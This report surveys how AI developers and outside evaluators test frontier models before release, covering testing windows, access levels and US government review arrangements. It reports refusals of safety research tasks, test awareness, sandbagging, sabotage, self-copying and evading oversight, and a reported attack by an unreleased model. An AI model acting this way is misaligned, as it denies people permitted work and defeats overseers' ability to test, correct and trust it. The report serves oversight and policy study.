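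The developer then compares the evidence with its thresholds. Google sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level to get a warning before a model reaches that level. Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google kept its safeguards in that area. When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it records this and chooses safeguards accordingly.

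A change in the thresholds can make successive models hard to compare. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Gemini 3 Pro did not, but Google had since revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to capability in isolation. A reader who saw only the two verdicts might wrongly conclude that the newer model was less capable.

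In 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed pass marks with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because tests chosen in advance can miss new risks. This relies more on staff judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

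People inside the company make the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report and decide what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

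### When a shorter assessment is sound

A company that releases several variants of a model in a year cannot run a long expert trial on each, and often would learn little from doing so. Whether a quicker assessment is enough depends on what has changed since the last full one.

One shortcut is to rely on the results for a stronger model, as Google did in August 2026 for a family of speech models that translate and transcribe. According to the model card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (Google DeepMind, 2026), Google had fully evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most generally capable models at the time, and neither had reached a Tracked or Critical Capability Level. Google found that the speech models had no meaningful new abilities in the relevant areas compared with those two, and concluded that the speech models were unlikely to reach a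 critical level either.

This inference is reasonable for a transcription tool. If a more capable model cannot give a novice enough help with a biological weapon, a model built to turn speech into text probably cannot either. The inference holds as long as the new model is weaker at every dangerous task, not just weaker overall. It would fail for a model that the developer had trained further on, say, finding software flaws, because that model could score lower on general benchmarks and still be better at cyberattacks.

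A new type of output can also weaken the inference. Live Translate produces speech, and a persuasive voice could aid manipulation in a way that text-based tests do not measure. Results for another model's capabilities also do not show that the safeguards work on the new one, since a filter that catches a dangerous request in writing may miss the same request in a recording. Google DeepMind gives its conclusion about the speech models' dangerous capabilities in the card without test scores, so readers cannot check the comparison.

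Testing an earlier checkpoint, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro, is sound if little training separates it from the final version and the developer then checks the final version for differences. But the last round of training might add an ability that this comparison misses. For example, the model might become better at planning a long cyberattack while its scores on general benchmarks stay the same. Late training can also change how readily a model refuses requests, so the results of safeguard and behaviour tests become outdated sooner than those of knowledge tests. A developer can reduce this risk by repeating a few of the most sensitive tests on the final version, especially those where the earlier version came close to a threshold.

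Some developers use automated tests in place of expert trials. These tests work best for showing that a model is not dangerous. As Google explains, the knowledge its multiple-choice questions test is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a low score is a sign of lower risk. A high score does not show that the model could help anyone carry out an attack.

In expert trials of Gemini 3 Pro, outside specialists in chemical and biological risks reported that the model could save time for technically trained people, but was of little use to people with less training and sometimes made them less effective. A multiple-choice score could not have shown this. An uplift trial can also test whether a model helps with laboratory work, where much of the skill is practical and hard to write down. Google used early results from one such trial, by Panoplia Laboratories, as evidence about Gemini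 3 Pro. This physical test was more realistic than the expert trials, but it had used the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The exception for trusted testers goes further, since the developer may run no full assessment. It is easiest to defend when the testers are few, known to the developer and closely monitored, and when the model resembles one the developer has already assessed. The case for it is weaker where accounts might be stolen, because a thief would get the same access as the tester. A small group also offers less protection if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, because a single agent with access to a company's network can do damage that depends little on the number of users.

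### Failures that a short test misses

If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests a developer sends it, its true failure rate may be zero or too low to show up in 1,000 trials.

If the model fails on a share *p* of such requests, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. At any higher rate, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time. This gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for large *n* is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

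For 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. If people then make 10 million similar requests, the test result is compatible with up to 30,000 failures. The actual failure rate may be lower than the bound, but lower rates can also do harm. A model that fails once in every 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, and it would fail about 1,000 times in 10 million requests. The developer would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a million.

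Capability tests often use far fewer tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 newer cybersecurity challenges. If those were a random sample from a large set of similar challenges, the model could still solve up to about 21% of the set, according to the exact formula.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If the 1,000 prompts are really 50 scenarios with 20 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the bound is closer to 6%.
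- The scoring catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%.
- The developer tested the same model, with the same safeguards and settings, that users will have.
- The test prompts resemble real use.

The last assumption is often the weakest, because a developer writes its test prompts before it knows what users will ask, and attackers look for the requests that work. Once someone shares a reliable jailbreak, others can reuse it, so the average failure rate on ordinary prompts is a poor measure of the danger from a determined attacker.

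Test awareness undermines the assumption even when the prompts look realistic to people. If a model recognises all 1,000 prompts as tests and behaves well for that reason, the developer has measured only how it behaves when it detects a test, and more prompts of the same kind would not help. If the model recognised only 900 of the 1,000, the other 100 would support a bound of only 3%, and the developer would usually not know which 100 they were.

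Some tests measure the abilities behind this problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness (discovering and using details of its own circumstances) and 1 of 4 on stealth (getting around oversight). Google treated both sets of challenges as exploratory. The scores suggest that the model had limited ability to deceive its testers in late 2025, but they are not evidence about later models. Anthropic expects to keep the risk of sabotage by its models under control but declines to guarantee it, partly because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

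### The dispute over timing

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, argues that a safety check before outsiders first get access can come too late to protect the public. Crash tests make sense for cars because a car endangers nobody until someone drives it, but a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue aims that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers.

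A test just before release comes too late for most of these dangers. METR also points out that a company can stop misuse by withdrawing access to the model, but somebody can steal the weights for as long as the company stores them. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, secure the weights, monitor internal use and publish their rules for disclosing dangerous capabilities.

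eWeek reported that an unreleased model was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI later concluded that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain highly capable models, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

Another objection to release-tied rules is that they can lower the quality of safety work. A release already involves many teams and a lot of pressure, and every new requirement can delay it. Safety staff may then have to rush a report that they could have done better with more time. Tying the work to releases may also encourage a company to treat a model as harmless until it is released. The proposed alternative is a report every quarter, or within about a month of a release, that also covers internal models far more capable than the public ones.

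One weakness of periodic reports is that a company may use or sell a model before reporting on it. Until it does report, the results for older models have to serve as evidence about the new one. That is tolerable if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards are strong enough for the models it may train over the next several months, but unsafe if capabilities jump between reports.

Testing on a fixed schedule can also lead to rushed work. Anthropic's original policy required a new round of tests every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid hurried, lower-quality tests. The length of the interval therefore matters, as well as whether a schedule or a release triggers the tests.

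The best argument for a check at release is that release changes the risk. Far more people can use the model, some of them will try to misuse it, and rare failures that never appeared in testing become likely. Before release, the developer can also still withhold the model from all outsiders. Because the company wants to start selling, a required check gives its safety staff some power to insist on changes. A quarterly report gives them less power, since the company loses no sales if the report is critical.

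METR accepts much of this. In its footnotes, METR calls testing before deployment probably necessary but insufficient, and says developers should not stop doing it. The disagreement is mainly about where to put extra effort. An early test can find dangerous capabilities before staff use the model widely, but developers need to test the final checkpoint to learn how well its safeguards work.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

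Anthropic's 2026 policy adopts periodic reporting but keeps some release checks. Anthropic intends its Risk Reports to be more thorough than its system cards and to remain valid for several months. The reports explain how a model's capabilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Each report must also review the company's decisions since the previous report to use the riskiest models internally, and consider whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

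A Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. A model released just after the first cut-off date could go almost seven months without a Risk Report, unless it is significantly more capable than its predecessors. Until then, readers would have to rely on its system card. For internal models, the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, which may be some time after staff began using it.

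Outsiders have only a limited role in checking these judgements. The policy requires an external review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed information essential for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the governance institute GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

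OpenAI responded by adding checks at earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. At release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

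Internal use is a separate stage because it gives a model more access. According to IT之家, OpenAI's staff can connect an internally deployed model to more of the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. Isolation offers less protection in this setting, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, technical restrictions and real-time monitoring. It has also built a "Control Room" that can halt output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These measures limit the damage from a model that misbehaves, but they don't replace testing that would find the problem beforehand.

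In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company acknowledged that such documents cannot yet match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, and it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. According to IT之家, OpenAI expects its safety cases to slow releases, which suggests that its safety staff still face pressure despite the new stages.

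Outside evaluators have begun to check some of this earlier work. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi. Their first assessments focus on training and internal use. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The post argues that the terms of the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

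Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This requirement would not depend on a schedule or a release, so it would cover both internal models and restricted previews, provided that developers could predict when a model was approaching the limit.

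OpenAI suggests basing the limits on other evaluations and on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

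## How long outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators can check a developer's judgement about a new model only if they get the model early enough to test it properly. Published access periods have usually been between three working days and four weeks long.

Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen that draws on system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research, and miclchen made spot checks and corrections but still advises readers to consult the originals. The UK institute's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's system card. The last column shows each window in working days, compared with the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice suggests. The conversion assumes that "days" means calendar days unless the source specifies otherwise.

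| Model and release date | Evaluator | Published window | Working days (share of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 (25%) |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks (METR) or 15 days (system card) | 11–15 (55–75%) |
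| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of evaluation | 15 (75%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release | At most 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 (30%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 (25%) |
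| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days | 6 (30%) |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days make three weeks.

### What the figures hide

Outside evaluators may have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, but it shared its preliminary results on 1 August and said the evaluation took three weeks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that the longest continuous access it had given any outside evaluator before deployment was between two and three weeks.

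Evaluators also lose time when the model changes during testing. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in its eight days, and METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. The UK institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, then found that its conclusions also appeared to hold for the final model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 used the released versions, but outside evaluators may not all have had those versions.

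The table also leaves out every model whose developer and evaluators published no dates. Google told the Future of Life Institute that its longest window for Gemini 2.5 Pro was between three and five weeks, and xAI claimed more than five weeks for Grok 4. Both windows are long compared with those in the table, but neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them what they received or how much of the time they could use. A ranking based only on published windows would penalise Anthropic and OpenAI for disclosing more.

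### The 20-day standard

Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires signatories to give both their own and outside evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. It cites at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and methods.

The Code's wording on the 20 days is looser than a requirement, although *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) at one point describes them as one. The appropriate time depends partly on how new the method is, so a developer could argue that a shorter window was enough for an evaluator repeating a familiar test. Three days would be harder to defend for a new test of a much more capable model.

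The Code also excuses a signatory from outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable model under the Code's criteria. The second is when it cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying those it has identified. A company that first contacts evaluators a week before release would struggle to qualify for the second exception. If it did qualify, it would still have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

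AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same number, but only for substantially novel systems. As miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to assess such systems. A minor update to a model that the evaluator already knows might therefore need less time.

None of the evaluation windows in the table clearly reached the 20 days that the Code gives as an example. GPT-5 came closest, because METR had the model for about 20 working days if it kept access until release day, but it spent only about three weeks on the evaluation. The UK institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the Code's figure. Anthropic had signed the Code, but the short test does not by itself prove a breach, because the figure is only an example and other evaluators also tested the model.

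### Three days, a week and a month

In three days, an evaluator can run its existing tests and compare the results with those for earlier models. The UK institute did this with Claude Opus 4.6. Its testers looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. They also found that the model refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5.

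These results are useful, but the institute noted that it had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and had tested no route to harm other than sabotaging safety research. It added that the model might sabotage work very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it. Three days leave little time to build new scenarios to test those possibilities.

A week allows some red-teaming and a few repairs to the test setup. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5, for example, included at least two to three days of red-teaming. But a week can be too short to find a model's limits. METR had six days with o1-preview and twelve with the smaller o1-mini. It found that neither exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities. Small changes to the scaffolding had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining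 failures looked fixable, so the measured score was closer to a minimum than a maximum.

Charnock and colleagues consider even three weeks a short time for an evaluation. They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can find obvious weaknesses using basic prompts, red-teaming and public benchmarks, but usually cannot design new methods, build scaffolding for the specific model or repeat failed tests. With 20 business days or more, evaluators can do this work and run each test enough times to get a reliable result.

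Doubling an evaluator's window more than doubles the time for testing, because setup takes about as long either way. Suppose an evaluator needs two days to prepare and can then run 100 independent trials a day. A three-day window leaves time for 100 trials. If the model fails in none of them, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3%. A 20-day window is less than seven times as long but leaves time for 18 times as many trials, and 1,800 trials without a failure would lower the bound to about 0.17%. A larger team could run more trials at once, provided that the developer allowed enough queries.

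Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer must assign staff to support the evaluators, and the release may be delayed. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a model can change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Repeating the most important tests on the final version reduces this problem, but only if the developer reserves a few days for them at the end.

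### Why Apollo Research did not assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, a Saturday, and another the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model often stated that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might have been a response to the test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo warned readers not to treat the work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

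In the UK institute's tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But when asked to pick out the evaluation from two conversations, it was right 80% of the time, while the older models were right 62% and 72% of the time. A model that rarely mentions a test may therefore still have noticed it. The results may differ from Apollo's because Apollo's scenarios were easier to recognise or because the checkpoints it tested behaved differently.

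This makes short windows a bigger problem than they were for earlier models. An evaluator with little time relies on existing tests, which are of little use once a model recognises them. More realistic tests take a long time to develop, and Apollo did not have that time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo had already raised test awareness as a concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might not have reflected its behaviour outside tests.

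Many readers would have been reassured if Apollo had reported finding nothing alarming. Apollo declined to do so, which made the limits of its evidence clear. Those limits matter for Anthropic's separate report on sabotage risk, which METR (2026) reviewed. Anthropic cited outside testing among its grounds for finding no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Apollo's work cannot support that finding, and the UK institute's work can support it only for sabotage of safety research.

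### Reports of shrinking windows

Evaluators and staff were complaining about having too little time to test models well before Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months in the past. Some o3 testers had less than a week, while GPT-4 testers had six months before its release in 2023. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

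OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it was confident in its methods. Heidecke argued that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Automation can shorten routine tests without making them worse, so OpenAI had a point. It helps less with dangers that testers have not yet thought of, like those that took two months to appear in GPT-4. It also mainly benefits a developer that keeps its tests connected to every new checkpoint, while an outside evaluator may have to adapt its software to each new model before automating anything.

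The published testing windows did not steadily shrink after 2024. METR had about a week with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, then around three weeks with o3 and GPT-5. The Financial Times' account of o3 can still be true, because OpenAI may have given METR more time than other testers. The UK institute had at most a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. These are only a few cases, and the differences may reflect the evaluators' schedules as well as the developers' choices.

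Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) described the same pressure across the industry. Some testers said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. A week of shared, limited access may therefore allow much less testing than a week of unrestricted use.

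Rising costs make this worse, because more demanding tests use more computing power and some need expensive material. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Giving evaluators more time would not solve that problem unless someone also paid for the tests.

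Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said evaluators face short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks because the arrangement is voluntary. Evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they test, because a company can refuse access to the next model. An evaluator that needs two more weeks can ask for them but usually cannot delay the release.

### Depth of access

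An evaluator's results also depend on what the evaluator can see and change in the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them fully examine and alter its internal states. Most outside evaluators get only black-box access, which can still vary a lot.

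Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working through a problem, are one example. They can show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused the task or chose to perform badly (sandbagging). METR had three weeks with o3, one of the longer windows in the table. Even so, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), METR warned that its evaluation was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had only limited information about the model.

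Evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse, to measure what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Under the EU Code, evaluation teams should get the version with the fewest safeguards, as well as reasoning traces and internal data where appropriate.

Evaluators can get more done in a short window if the developer tells them which tests it ran and how, because they can then look for gaps instead of repeating its work. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That was better than no information, but METR would have needed the results themselves to check the claim.

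The companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute in 2025 show how much the testing time and access they gave outside evaluators differed. The institute relied on published documents for Anthropic, and its summary doesn't give the longest testing window or the deepest level of access Anthropic allowed.

| Developer and model | Longest window | Deepest access for any outside evaluator | Right to publish |
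|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Not given | After company review, with possible cuts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2–3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | With approval for tests before release; freely for independent tests of the released model |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–5 weeks | Model with safety filters off | Not given |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | After company review, with possible cuts |

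Z.ai, a Chinese developer, described the most generous terms. It said it gives evaluators helpful-only or base-model access with no limit on the number of requests, and lets them publish after release without its approval. Like the other survey answers, this one is self-reported.

Whoever controls publication decides whether anyone else learns what an evaluator found. OpenAI had the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report appeared in its system card, although it also let METR publish its own full report on GPT-5. Google's staff rated the severity of outside testers' findings and wrote the reports themselves. A developer has good reason to remove instructions for an attack or details of an unfixed flaw. But if it can also remove an unfavourable conclusion or a complaint about the time allowed, the published results may make its testing look better than it was.

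More access also creates risks for the developer. Someone with detailed output probabilities can work out facts about a model's size and design, and a leaked list of weaknesses in its filters would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, letting evaluators work on site and closing accounts after an agreed period. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access when a model is a step change or the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. But an evaluator with three days could make little use of white-box access, because retraining a model or studying its internal states takes time.

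### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators be embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could develop tests on early checkpoints long before a release, watch how the model changed during training and follow up on odd behaviour while the developer could still correct it. A few days with the final version might then be enough to confirm earlier results. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has argued, like METR, that a model can cause harm before its release.

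OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators begin with training and internal use. Such agreements could replace a pre-release testing window only if they also covered the final model and its safeguards.

Embedding evaluators in the company also makes them more dependent on it. They may need its permission to enter the building, use its computers and discuss what they saw. A promise of employee-level access is more useful if the contract also protects the evaluators' right to publish and prevents the company from ending the arrangement over an unwelcome result. Otherwise, evaluators could learn much more about a model and still be unable to warn anyone before its release.

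## Government access before release in the United States

No federal law requires developers to let the US government test a model before its release. Like METR or Apollo Research, the government relies on voluntary agreements, but it can put far more pressure on a company that hesitates. Its two arrangements are CAISI's agreements with developers, the first of which date from 2024, and a framework that President Donald Trump ordered in June 2026 for models with advanced hacking abilities.

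### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as nonbinding memorandums that gave the institute access to models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute and renegotiated both agreements.

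On 5 May 2026 CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how many were done before release, which models they covered or how long they lasted.

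Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The tests cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

CAISI is small and unstable. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The administration has also renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

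CAISI has stopped publishing its results too, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials there could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

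### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing because he disliked parts of the order, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version allows up to 30 days.

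The full text is in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies create a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
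2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that description.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
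5. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

The early access is meant to let defenders use a powerful model before attackers can, so that they have a chance to repair their systems first. Section 2 of the order creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The section also directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

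The final clause of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This limit applies only to section 3, so officials can still use their powers under other laws, such as export controls.

The order leaves CAISI's role unclear. It does not name the centre, and the agencies in charge only have to consult NIST.

| | CAISI's agreements | The June 2026 order |
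|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA's director designating models |
| Which models | Those that developers agree to share | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability |
| Time with the model | No standard length announced; one week for Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Published results | None recently | None required, and the benchmark is classified |

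### The 30 days are not a waiting period

Many accounts describe the order as a 30-day wait before public release. Mitchell wrote that it asked companies to give the government 30 days to review models "before release", and The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) described the review as an enforced pause. The Congressional Research Service's otherwise careful *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to "a window of 30 days", omitting the order's words "up to".

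Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, it could give the government access on 1 September, on 28 September or not at all. The 30-day maximum counts back from the partners' access, not the public's. The developer could also bring the public release forward to 2 October without departing from the order. If officials found something alarming in September, the order would give them no power to stop either release.

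The window is at most 20 to 22 working days before subtracting holidays, which is about what the EU's Code of Practice suggests for outside evaluation. A developer could offer only three days and still fit the order's wording.

The framework that implements the order may add a restriction that the order does not contain. The Blaze, relaying what three sources told Axios, reported that the developer's employees face limits on using a model for 30 days while the government reviews it. If the report is right, taking part could slow a company's internal work even when it does not delay the release.

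### A framework that only some have read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finalised the framework and would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details. CBS News reported in September that the White House had still not published the framework.

Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models and exempts open ones, and that the government examines models in secure environments. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had read the rules, while developers of open-source models were largely not shown them. The exemption may spare those developers a review, but they cannot check how far it extends without the text.

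Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain the framework, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). It had also asked for documents that identify the trusted partners and the legal authority for the framework. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and was withholding every page. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Protect Democracy posted the reply online, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it.

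The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged internal communications. The exemption for internal communications does not fit well with a finished document that companies have read, but a valid claim of classification would be enough to withhold it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

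Little is known about how the framework works in practice. Google used the process for its Gemini 4 Argon model, but there is no public list of the developers that take part, the models the NSA has designated or the partners that received them.

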